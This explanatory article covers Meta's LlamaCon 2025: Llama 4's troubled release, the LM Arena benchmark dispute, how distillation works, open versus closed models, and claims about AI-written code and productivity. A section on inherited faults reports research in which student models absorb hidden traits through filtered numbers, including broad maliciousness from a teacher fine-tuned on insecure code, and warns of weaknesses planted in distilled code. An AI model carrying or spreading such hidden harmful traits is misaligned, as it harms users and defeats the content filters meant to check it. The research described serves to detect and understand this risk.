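# Mark Zuckerberg's conversations with Satya Nadella and Ali Ghodsi at LlamaCon 2025

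## What was LlamaCon, and what had happened to Llama before it?

LlamaCon was a one-day developer conference that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, held in Menlo Park, California, on 29 April 2025. It was the company's first conference about Llama, its family of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, talked on stage with Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data and AI company Databricks, in the morning, and with Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, in the late afternoon. The two conversations covered open models, the code that AI was already writing at their companies, and how long AI would take to raise productivity.

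LlamaCon came at an awkward time for Meta. The company had released Llama 4 three and a half weeks earlier, many developers had received it badly, and Meta had spent part of April answering accusations about the new models' test scores.

### Llama and the people who used it

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them, subject to the maker's licence. Only the maker and its licensed partners have a closed model's parameters, and outsiders can only send the model requests through an app or a paid service. Llama is open-weight, while the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT were closed. Zuckerberg and his guests usually said "open source" instead of "open-weight", but stricter definitions of open source allow no restrictions on use, and Llama's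 licence has some, notably for very large companies.

Llama 3 had won developers over largely through its range of sizes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recounted the releases in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. Meta began in April 2024 with models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In July it added one of 405 billion. Willison considered it the most impressive open-weight model of its time, but it was too big for most people's hardware. In September Meta released models of 1 billion and 3 billion, which ran on his iPhone, and one of 11 billion, which ran on his Mac and could interpret images. In December it released a new 70-billion model, which also ran on his Mac and which Meta said performed about as well as the 405-billion one. Zuckerberg said the 8-billion version was the most popular Llama 3 model.

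A company could also fine-tune such a model by training it further on a narrower set of its own data. Spotify engineer Karim Liman-Tinguiri told a LlamaCon session that the company's fine-tuned Llama kept down the cost and delay of features such as AI playlists, according to Engadget's running report from the venue, *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025). Spotify had launched its AI DJ in 2023 on OpenAI's models and later moved to Llama.

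### The Llama 4 release

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. Huang and Palazzolo had reported snags and a delay the day before, as they noted in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut*. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), introduced two models for download, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion, and previewed Behemoth, a model of nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training. Meta had used Behemoth as a "teacher" whose outputs the smaller models learned to imitate, a method called distillation.

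Scout and Maverick each use only 17 billion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word) because they are "mixture of experts" models, a design new to Llama. Some of Maverick's layers contain 128 blocks of parameters, called experts, plus one block that every token passes through. The model uses only one expert per token in each of these layers, so it produces answers faster and with less computation. But the next token may need a different expert, so the machine must keep all 400 billion of Maverick's parameters in memory.

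This design suits a data centre much better than a home computer. Even when shrunk to four bits per parameter, a common technique, Scout needs about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta pointed out that it fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, but Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quoted, noted that it does not fit even on two Nvidia 4090s, the top cards of the previous consumer range. Llama 4 had no model for a phone or an ordinary laptop. It also had no reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering and costs more per answer.

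Early tests were poor as well. VentureBeat reported one in which Maverick solved 16% of 225 coding tasks, well below two older models, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An anonymous forum post alleged that Meta's managers had suggested mixing test questions into the training data. Nobody verified the post, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the allegation. He said the quality was uneven because some hosting companies had not yet set up the models properly. Willison's experience partly supports that explanation. When he first asked Scout to summarise a long discussion, it produced repetitive junk until it reached its length limit. Through another host, it followed his instructions, though its summary was very short. But faulty hosting could not explain what had happened on LM Arena.

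### The LM Arena dispute

LM Arena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site estimates a score for each model from millions of these "battles", using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a model with score A should beat a model with score B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

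Meta's announcement gave Maverick a score of 1417, and the leaderboard ranked it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison at first assumed this was the model he could download, then added a correction. Meta had written that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it described elsewhere as "optimized for conversationality" and had not released. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had previously worked at Meta, called the comparison "sneaky" and the results "fake". He also thought that the tuned version's juvenile tone was hurting Llama's reputation, and that the downloadable model was "quite smart".

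LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena published more than 2,000 battles for inspection, promised to add the downloadable Maverick to the ranking, and said Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". According to The Decoder, the published battles showed long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. The downloadable Maverick entered the ranking in 32nd place.

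Meta did not deny using a special version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Zuckerberg went further in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that came out on the day of LlamaCon but was not part of it. When Patel told him that Maverick ranked 35th, Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He said that many benchmarks were "quite easily gameable" and that chasing them had led Meta astray, so it now judged its models by how much people valued them in its own assistant, Meta AI. The argument has some force because, as he noted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he called a great model, was not near the top of the Arena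 either. However, it does not explain why Meta had put the 1417 score in its launch announcement.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, made a wider criticism of the leaderboard. The researchers sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 and looked for models being tested without a public identity. They counted 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard, all in March, and 16 more on the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and the start-up Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic labs.

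Their objection was statistical, since every measured score rests on a limited number of votes and is therefore partly luck. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will on average pick one that was lucky as well as good, so the highest score is expected to be above what any single variant would average. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the body of the paper.

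They also tried it on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much spread the researchers had assumed between variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It added that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many variants as capacity allowed.

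LMArena has the better case on the size of the luck effect, since luck does average out as new votes come in. But voters also really do like some variants more than others, and more votes do not remove that advantage. LMArena regards testing variants as a service, because it helps companies find their best model. Willison thought that LMArena's first reply to the paper had missed the point, which was that the leaderboard rewards companies for gaming it if they can enter dozens of variants and quietly withdraw the losers. LMArena had its reputation to protect, and the Cohere researchers had a competitor's interest, which they disclosed. LMArena did concede some ground by promising to state openly that companies may test several variants, and to mark a score as provisional when a company had tested more than ten at once.

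None of this proves that the Maverick with 1417 points was the best of 27, because Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants but could not see their scores. The case against Meta is simply that LMArena's policy was to publish scores only for models the public could use, but Maverick's score belonged to a model the public could not download.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving on bad terms, so his account calls for some caution, but it fits what Meta had already conceded about LM Arena and extends it to other tests. It does not support the anonymous claim about training on test questions.

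### The day of the conference

LlamaCon was small by Meta's standards. Engadget's reporter, who had covered the company for more than a decade, found it more relaxed than Connect, Meta's main annual conference, and only 867 people were watching on YouTube a few minutes before it started. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, gave the opening keynote with Manohar Paluri, a vice president of AI, and Angela Fan, a research scientist. It lasted about half an hour, and Zuckerberg's talk with Ghodsi followed. Developer sessions filled the afternoon, and Zuckerberg's talk with Nadella, scheduled for four o'clock, ended the day somewhat behind schedule.

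Meta released no new model at LlamaCon, though Zuckerberg mentioned that a smaller Llama 4, known inside Meta as "Little Llama", was on its way. The main news for developers was the Llama API, a service through which their programs could use Llama on Meta's computers. Until then Meta had mostly left it to other companies to run Llama for developers. Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025) described a free preview for a limited number of applicants, with tools for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Developers could run the resulting model elsewhere, and Meta promised not to train on their data. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, offered faster versions of Llama 4 through the same service.

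Meta also released security tools, including Llama Guard 4, and awarded more than $1.5 million in grants to ten organisations building on Llama. It said Llama had been downloaded over one billion times in a little more than two years, a count of downloads rather than people. That morning, before the keynote, Meta had announced a Meta AI app for the general public, a rival to ChatGPT with a feed where users could see how others were using the assistant.

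### What business Ghodsi and Nadella had with Meta

Ghodsi co-founded Databricks, which makes software that companies use to manage their data and build AI applications with it. In January 2025, Databricks (2025) announced that Meta had joined as a "strategic investor" in a funding round that valued Databricks at $62 billion. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Ghodsi said then that the investment would deepen the two companies' work together on Llama. So when he praised Llama on stage, he was praising an investor's product, though he also had customers who used it.

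Meta listed Databricks and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as Llama 4 partners. Both companies charge customers to run models on their platforms, whoever made them. But Microsoft was also the main backer of OpenAI, one of Meta's chief rivals in AI. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to TechSpot, and held a stake of about 32%. Engadget's reporter could not recall Zuckerberg and Nadella ever sharing a stage and called Nadella's place on the programme "somewhat surprising".

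The day before LlamaCon, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were "drifting apart", in part over how much computing power Microsoft gave OpenAI. The two companies stayed together. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft kept about 27% of OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a year later OpenAI was bringing Microsoft $10 billion in a single quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

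At LlamaCon, Zuckerberg raised the partnership and said that Microsoft had also supported open models. Nadella avoided discussing OpenAI and talked about his and Microsoft's history with open-source software.

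## Why did the speakers favour open models, and how does distillation work?

Zuckerberg told Ghodsi that open models would win partly because there were now so many of them. Developers had only a few to choose from a year earlier. He pointed out that by April 2025 Google, Mistral and DeepSeek all offered open models and OpenAI was about to, according to an attendee's summary in AEI's *Agents, Access, and Advantage* (2025). Developers could "mix and match" these models and take the best parts of each, whereas a closed model offers only what one company has put into it. Zuckerberg therefore expected open models to overtake closed ones in quality.

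He gave Patel a different forecast, that open models would become the most used in 2025. A cheap model that anyone can adapt may well have more users than the best model without being as good, so one forecast could come true without the other.

The forecast about quality is harder to defend. Mixing open models gives a developer the strongest open model for each task, which may still be weaker than the strongest closed one. Closed labs can also download open models and learn from them, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation* reports that Nadella criticised this rule in 2026.

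Still, mixing had already produced at least one impressive model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra, which outperformed DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 at less than half its size. Nvidia had shrunk Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, trained it on answers written by R1, and then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The model needed this last stage to surpass R1.

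### What Ghodsi and Nadella wanted from open models

According to Engadget, Ghodsi said that Llama helped Databricks keep prices down for its customers, and that companies were using it in ways a closed model would not have allowed. One customer he cited was Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service that uses a customised Llama to identify people at risk of self-harm or suicide. An open-weight model suits such work because the service can adapt it to its own conversations and decide where they are sent.

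Zuckerberg had made the point about control more bluntly in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from the same week. He said the owner of a closed model can change it overnight and break a customer's app, or refuse requests it does not like. He also said that building on other companies' closed platforms had made Meta more eager to invest in open ones.

Ghodsi also said that many Databricks customers were using Llama "on top of" DeepSeek. He may have been thinking of the Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and released in January 2025. If so, his customers were already combining models, but they relied on DeepSeek for the reasoning that Llama lacked. He asked Zuckerberg for a Meta reasoning model ("We'd love to see it. Nudge, nudge"), smaller models and closer integration of agents. Zuckerberg could only promise Little Llama. Winkler, in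 *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, observed that Alibaba had met all three requests much better the evening before, when it presented its open Qwen3 models.

Winkler was less convinced by Ghodsi's claim that models able to read very long inputs would make document search unnecessary. Companies commonly have a program search their files and pass only the relevant passages to the model. Llama 4 Scout can take in up to 10 million tokens, so a company could in principle give it everything at once. But the model would have to process all that text to answer a question, and Winkler pointed out that search is more efficient by many orders of magnitude. Ghodsi's claim is also odd alongside a request for smaller, cheaper models.

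Nadella thought customers needed both open and closed models, a view that also suited Microsoft's cloud business. Zuckerberg, by contrast, thought one kind would win. "I'm not dogmatic about closed source or open source," Nadella said, according to Briefly's *Open source has a 'massive role to play' in AI orchestration platforms*, a summary of an InfoWorld report. He considered open models especially useful to companies that wanted to fine-tune on their own data.

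Nadella's most specific idea was a "distillation factory", a Microsoft cloud service that would turn large general models into small ones for particular tasks. Each business using Microsoft 365, the company's office software, could then have lightweight agents fitted to its own work. GeekWire (2025) attributed the phrase to Nadella. Sharma (2025) wrote in *5 Insights by Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg on the Future* that Zuckerberg introduced it and Nadella expanded on it, but her article loosely paraphrases the whole conversation. In both accounts, Nadella explained what Microsoft would build. He described distillation as "like magic" and considered it one of the most powerful uses of open models.

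### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The small model, or "student", learns from the teacher's output because that output contains more information than the right answer alone. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

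p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the "temperature", which is normally 1. Suppose the teacher must complete "The capital of Australia is" and has only three candidates: Canberra with a score of 4, Sydney with 2 and Paris with 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

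An ordinary training text would show the student only that the next word is Canberra, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more sensible mistake than Paris. Raising the temperature "softens" the probabilities by giving unlikely words more weight, so the student learns more from them.

Training then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures its error:

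loss = α × (error on the real next word) + (1 − α) × T² × KL

The setting α determines the relative weight of the real text and the teacher in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities q_i are from the teacher's p_i, with both at temperature T. It is the sum of p_i × log(p_i / q_i) over all tokens, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. In the example, a student that gave each city a probability of one third would have a KL of about 0.27 at temperature 2. Softening the probabilities shrinks the teacher's influence on training by a factor of roughly T², so the KL term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

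In an experiment with handwritten digits, Hinton and his colleagues showed how much a student model can learn from these probabilities. They removed every 3 from the student's training images, so the student learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. After the researchers corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

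Meta used a version of this method for Llama 4, changing the balance between Behemoth's probabilities and the real text as training went on. The Next Platform's *With Its Llama API Service, Meta Platforms Finally Becomes A Cloud* (2025) explained that Behemoth was very expensive to run, with 288 billion parameters active for each token, about 17 times as many as Maverick. Zuckerberg told Patel that "the whole value" of such a model lay in distilling it into something people would want to run.

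Most developers use a simpler method. They have the teacher generate answers to many questions, then fine-tune the student on those answers as ordinary text. This discards the probabilities, but it works across model families. Llama and DeepSeek's models divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not correspond, but any model can be fine-tuned on written answers. The method also works with closed models, whose makers seldom reveal the full probabilities, though their terms of service may forbid it.

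The two methods can also be combined by letting the student write the answers and using the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of this on a model with 8 billion parameters. The student scored 74% on a mathematics competition, against 68% for the same model after reinforcement learning, and its training took about a tenth of the computing time.

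### How much of the teacher survives?

Zuckerberg told Patel that distillation could capture "probably 90 or 95%" of a large model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. DeepSeek's R1 provides a good test because it has 671 billion parameters and one of its Llama students has 70 billion, almost exactly a tenth. DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. It published these scores, in per cent, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

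| Test | R1 (671 billion) | Llama student (70 billion) | Llama student (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8 | 70.0 | 50.4 |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | 97.3 | 94.5 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5 | 65.2 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 65.9 | 57.5 | 39.6 |

The larger student's scores were 87% to 97% of its teacher's, so Zuckerberg's figure was only slightly too high. The smaller student's score was 92% of its teacher's on the easier mathematics test, but only 60% to 69% on the other tests. Small models lose the most on hard problems, so comparing scores on an easy test overstates how much of the teacher's ability the student has kept.

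Some of that ability was there before distillation. The 70-billion-parameter student began as Llama 3.3, which scored about 50% on the science test by Meta's measurement. If Meta's and DeepSeek's measurements are comparable, distillation closed about 70% of the gap between Llama and R1.

Zuckerberg also described the trade-off as "95% of the intelligence at 10% of the cost", but the cost figure does not follow from the difference in size. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while its Llama student uses all 70 billion. The student needs about a tenth of the memory but does nearly twice the arithmetic per token. Memory matters more to someone with one machine, but a company serving millions of requests would have to consider both.

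### Can a student inherit its teacher's faults?

Zuckerberg raised a security problem with Patel that Engadget, GeekWire and Winkler do not report him raising on stage. If developers distil from many models, including Chinese ones, their own models may pick up those models' values as well as their skills. He recalled that French testers had found an early Llama model fluent but somehow American in how it thought about the world. He said Meta had found distilling general language "quite fraught" for this reason.

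He thought reasoning was safer to distil when someone could check the answers. A foreign model is unlikely to corrupt a student model through deceptive solutions to mathematics problems. Code worried him more, because a model with ties to another government might write programs with hidden weaknesses that that government's intelligence services could exploit. He proposed distilling only checkable material, running security filters such as Meta's Llama Guard and Code Shield over it, and having experts search the finished student for bad behaviour. With those precautions, he said, developers could probably distil reasoning "quite securely".

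Less than three months later, Cloud, Le and colleagues published experiments on almost exactly this question in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked each model for its favourite animal, the original named the owl 12% of the time and the student more than 60% of the time.

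Harmful traits passed through the numbers too. In another experiment the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly malicious after the researchers trained it on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to innocent questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. Code and step-by-step mathematics, the kind of material Zuckerberg considered fairly safe, also transmitted traits, even after the researchers had filtered the mathematics for correct answers and harmless content.

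But the effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher could not pass its preferences to a Qwen student. Cloud and his colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and training has moved the teacher slightly in some direction. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its parameters cannot move away from the teacher's direction and will usually move along it. Training on the numbers can therefore pass on a preference for owls without the numbers containing any message about owls, because it moves the student's parameters the way the teacher's went. The same training would move a model with different parameters differently.

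In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced the transfer to a small set of tokens where a teacher with a different preference would have written something else. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually had the same result, which suggests that an accidental transfer would be fairly fragile.

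Given these results, Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for DeepSeek than for Llama itself. When a company trains Llama on a Chinese model's mathematics, the teacher and student come from different model families, so the hidden channel should be weak or absent. The risk is greater when both are versions of the same Llama model. Chris Cox said at LlamaCon that developers had made tens of thousands of Llama derivatives. Anyone who uses an unfamiliar one to write training data for another copy of the same base model could pass on traits that no content filter would find. Weaknesses planted in code are a separate problem. They can pass between families because the student copies them from the text itself, and testing that a program gives the right output does not show that it is secure.

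### Was Llama open source?

Llama's licence was too restrictive for it to count as open source in the strict sense. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed Meta's permission to use it. Developers had to display "Built with Llama" and start the name of any model they trained with Llama's help with "Llama". The naming rule covered distilled models too, so someone who combined Llama with DeepSeek had to start the new model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek's R1 came under the MIT licence, which has no naming rule.

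Europeans faced a larger obstacle. The licence did not allow people or companies based in the European Union to use Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and every Llama 4 model is multimodal. Europeans could still use products others had built with these models. Winkler noted that nobody on stage mentioned this exclusion or the more liberal licences of Llama's competitors.

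Patel asked Zuckerberg whether the licence terms should be less onerous. Zuckerberg replied that Meta was spending many billions of dollars on the models, and that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google should at least talk to Meta before they "turn around and sell our model". He said he had heard complaints from "open-source purists" but not from companies refusing to use Llama, and that he would reconsider if the licence began to drive people away. This is a reasonable defence of the 700-million clause, which affected very few companies, but it doesn't cover the naming rule or the European exclusion, which also affected small developers.

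Llama was far from the only open model to fall short of the strictest standard, the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. But the definition also prohibits discrimination against persons or groups, and Llama's terms discriminated by licensees' size and location.

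### How far behind are open models now?

Open models had been catching up quickly when Zuckerberg made his forecast. SemiAnalysis compared successive generations on a scale where the best model of each era scores 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. According to a LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1 and three months before LlamaCon.

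Open models have not overtaken closed ones in quality since then. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and open models held the next four. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in ability similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

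In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. The LessWrong post, which used 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better predict how it will handle new work.

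A lag of a few months matters little to companies that want a cheap model for a settled task, as in most of Ghodsi's examples, but it matters more to people who want the hardest work done. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models make older tasks much cheaper but remain in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

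## How much code did they say AI writes, and what did they expect it to do for productivity?

When Zuckerberg asked how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing, Nadella estimated "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today". A repo, or repository, stores a project's code and the history of changes to it.

Reports differ on his next few words. GeekWire quotes him as saying "and some of our projects", while the transcript of a clip in The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025) has "in some of our projects", which would limit the figure to part of Microsoft's work. Communications of the ACM took him to mean that AI had written some projects entirely.

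Nadella added that the share depended on the kind of code. According to Winkler, he said AI was especially good at writing test code, which checks whether other programs work. Crouse (2025) reported in *Microsoft CEO Nadella* that AI was also doing better in Python than in C++. Python manages memory automatically, but C++ leaves much of that to the programmer, so a small mistake can crash a program or open it to attack. Large parts of Windows are written in C++ and C, so AI was weaker on some of the code that Microsoft most depends on.

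Nadella then asked Zuckerberg the same question, but Zuckerberg had no figure for Meta. He said it was hard to tell how much of this code AI had written by itself and how much it had only completed, according to Techzine's *AI writes 30-40% of Microsoft code*.

### What did Zuckerberg bet on?

Zuckerberg offered a forecast instead. In the clip, he says that Meta's main project in this area is an AI engineer "to advance the Llama development itself". He says the company is betting that within the next year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI", and that the share will rise after that.

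He was therefore talking about Llama, but the Manila Times wrote in a caption that AI would handle half of Meta's software development. Readers of Crouse could easily get the same impression, because she quoted the bet first and mentioned Llama only afterwards. Meta's software development covers much more than Llama, since the company's engineers also maintain Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the advertising system that pays for them.

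The title of Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* overstates a second forecast in the same way. Zuckerberg told Patel that AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts" within 12 to 18 months. The efforts he had just described were a coding agent and a research agent, both meant to advance "Llama research specifically".

Zuckerberg was describing agents that could take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team", not autocomplete, which finishes code that a programmer has started. Patel recalled that Zuckerberg had also expected models to match mid-level engineers by the end of 2025.

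The two forecasts are compatible because developing a model involves more than writing code. It also includes choosing training data, designing experiments and interpreting the results, so AI could write most of the code for Llama while people still did most of the development.

### A share of which code?

Nadella's figure is hard to believe if he meant all the code Microsoft had. Suppose a repository contains 10 million lines at the end of a year, 1 million of them new, and AI wrote 250,000 of the new ones. AI wrote 25% of the new code but only 2.5% of all the code. To reach 25% of the whole repository, AI would have had to write 2.5 million lines, which is all the code added in two and a half years at that rate, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had been on general sale for less than three years.

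Nadella probably meant new code, or particular projects. Techzine reported that most of the AI-written code was for new projects. In a project started from scratch, AI's share of the new code is the same as its share of all the code.

According to Engadget, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in late 2024 that AI generated a quarter of the company's new code. By April 2025 he put the share at just over 30%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft's code* (2025). That appears similar to Microsoft's share, but the article cautioned that it was unclear how either company measured its figure.

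Techzine's range of 30 to 40% almost certainly comes from a different measure, the acceptance rate, which is the proportion of a coding assistant's suggestions that engineers keep. It is a poor guide to AI's share of the finished code. If an assistant suggests 1,000 lines and engineers keep 400 and type another 1,600, the acceptance rate is 40% but AI has written 20% of the code. If they type only 400, the acceptance rate is still 40% but AI's share is 50%.

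The figures also depend on what counts as written by AI. Techzine pointed out that if autocomplete counts, AI has been writing much of people's email for years. A company must also decide how to count a line that AI suggested and an engineer then rewrote. These choices could easily change a figure by more than the difference between Microsoft's and Google's. They will also affect any test of the prediction by Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that AI would write more than 95% of all code by 2030.

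### Does more AI code mean more output?

Even an exact share would not show how much more engineers get done, because they spend much of their time on other things. A simple formula gives the time that the same work takes with AI, as a fraction of the time it took before:

new time = (1 − c) + c × (1 − h + h / s)

Here c is the fraction of working time spent coding, h is the fraction of coding that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. Suppose coding takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI doubles the speed of half of it. The same work then takes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925 of the original time, so the engineer can do 1 / 0.925 times as much, a gain of about 8%. If AI did all the coding instantly, the gain would be only 43%, because design, meetings and reviewing other people's work would take as long as before.

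The 8% gain also depends on AI creating no extra work. The example saves three hours in a 40-hour week, so an engineer who spends three more hours checking and repairing the AI's code saves no time overall.

When LlamaCon took place, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was running a trial that showed this problem was real. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

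Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they thought they had saved 20%. They had accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so AI can slow people down even with an acceptance rate like the one Techzine seems to have used.

The trial was small, with only sixteen people, and the margin of error ran from 2% to 39%. These programmers also knew their projects so well that AI was less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer. But the trial gives good reason to distrust impressions of how much time AI saves, including those of chief executives.

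METR did not find the same slowdown in a second experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February 2026, reported that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less. Both results were also consistent with no effect, but METR thought the real gains were probably larger. Some programmers had refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and many who did join had held back tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed much of the work where AI helped most.

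Meta reported a bigger gain. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Among the heaviest users of AI coding tools, output had risen 80% in a year. These are Meta's own figures, and the heaviest users may already have been unusually productive. By the formula above, if coding took 30% of engineers' time, AI would have had to eliminate about 77% of that coding time to raise output by 30%. Either Meta's engineers spent more of their time coding, or agents were helping with other work too, or Meta's measure of output mostly counted code.

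The deadline for Zuckerberg's one-year bet passed at the end of April 2026, and the 18 months he gave Patel ended in October. Li's figures cover all of Meta's engineers, so they don't show how much of Llama's development AI was doing, and Meta has since turned to newer models. But they make "half the development" look optimistic. If AI did half the work and people did as much as before, output per person would double, and Meta was reporting a 30% rise three months before the April deadline. His forecast about code has held up better, at least for the industry, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

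### Could AI speed up its own development?

Meta had a reason to put its best agents to work on Llama before its other products. Patel described an argument, which he attributed to rival labs, that once AI can do the work of software engineers and AI researchers, a company could run millions of copies of it. Those copies could repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months and then build on the result, a runaway process known as an intelligence explosion. The first company to get there would be the first to have superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

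Zuckerberg called the argument "pretty compelling" and said it was why Meta had a big coding effort, but he disagreed about the speed. "Solve one bottleneck, you get another bottleneck", he said. Training better models takes more computing power, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity takes time to build however good the software is. Nvidia has to get each new generation of chips working reliably, and the builder needs permits, a building, networking and energy. People also need time to learn to use AI assistants, and the assistants need time to build up knowledge of their users.

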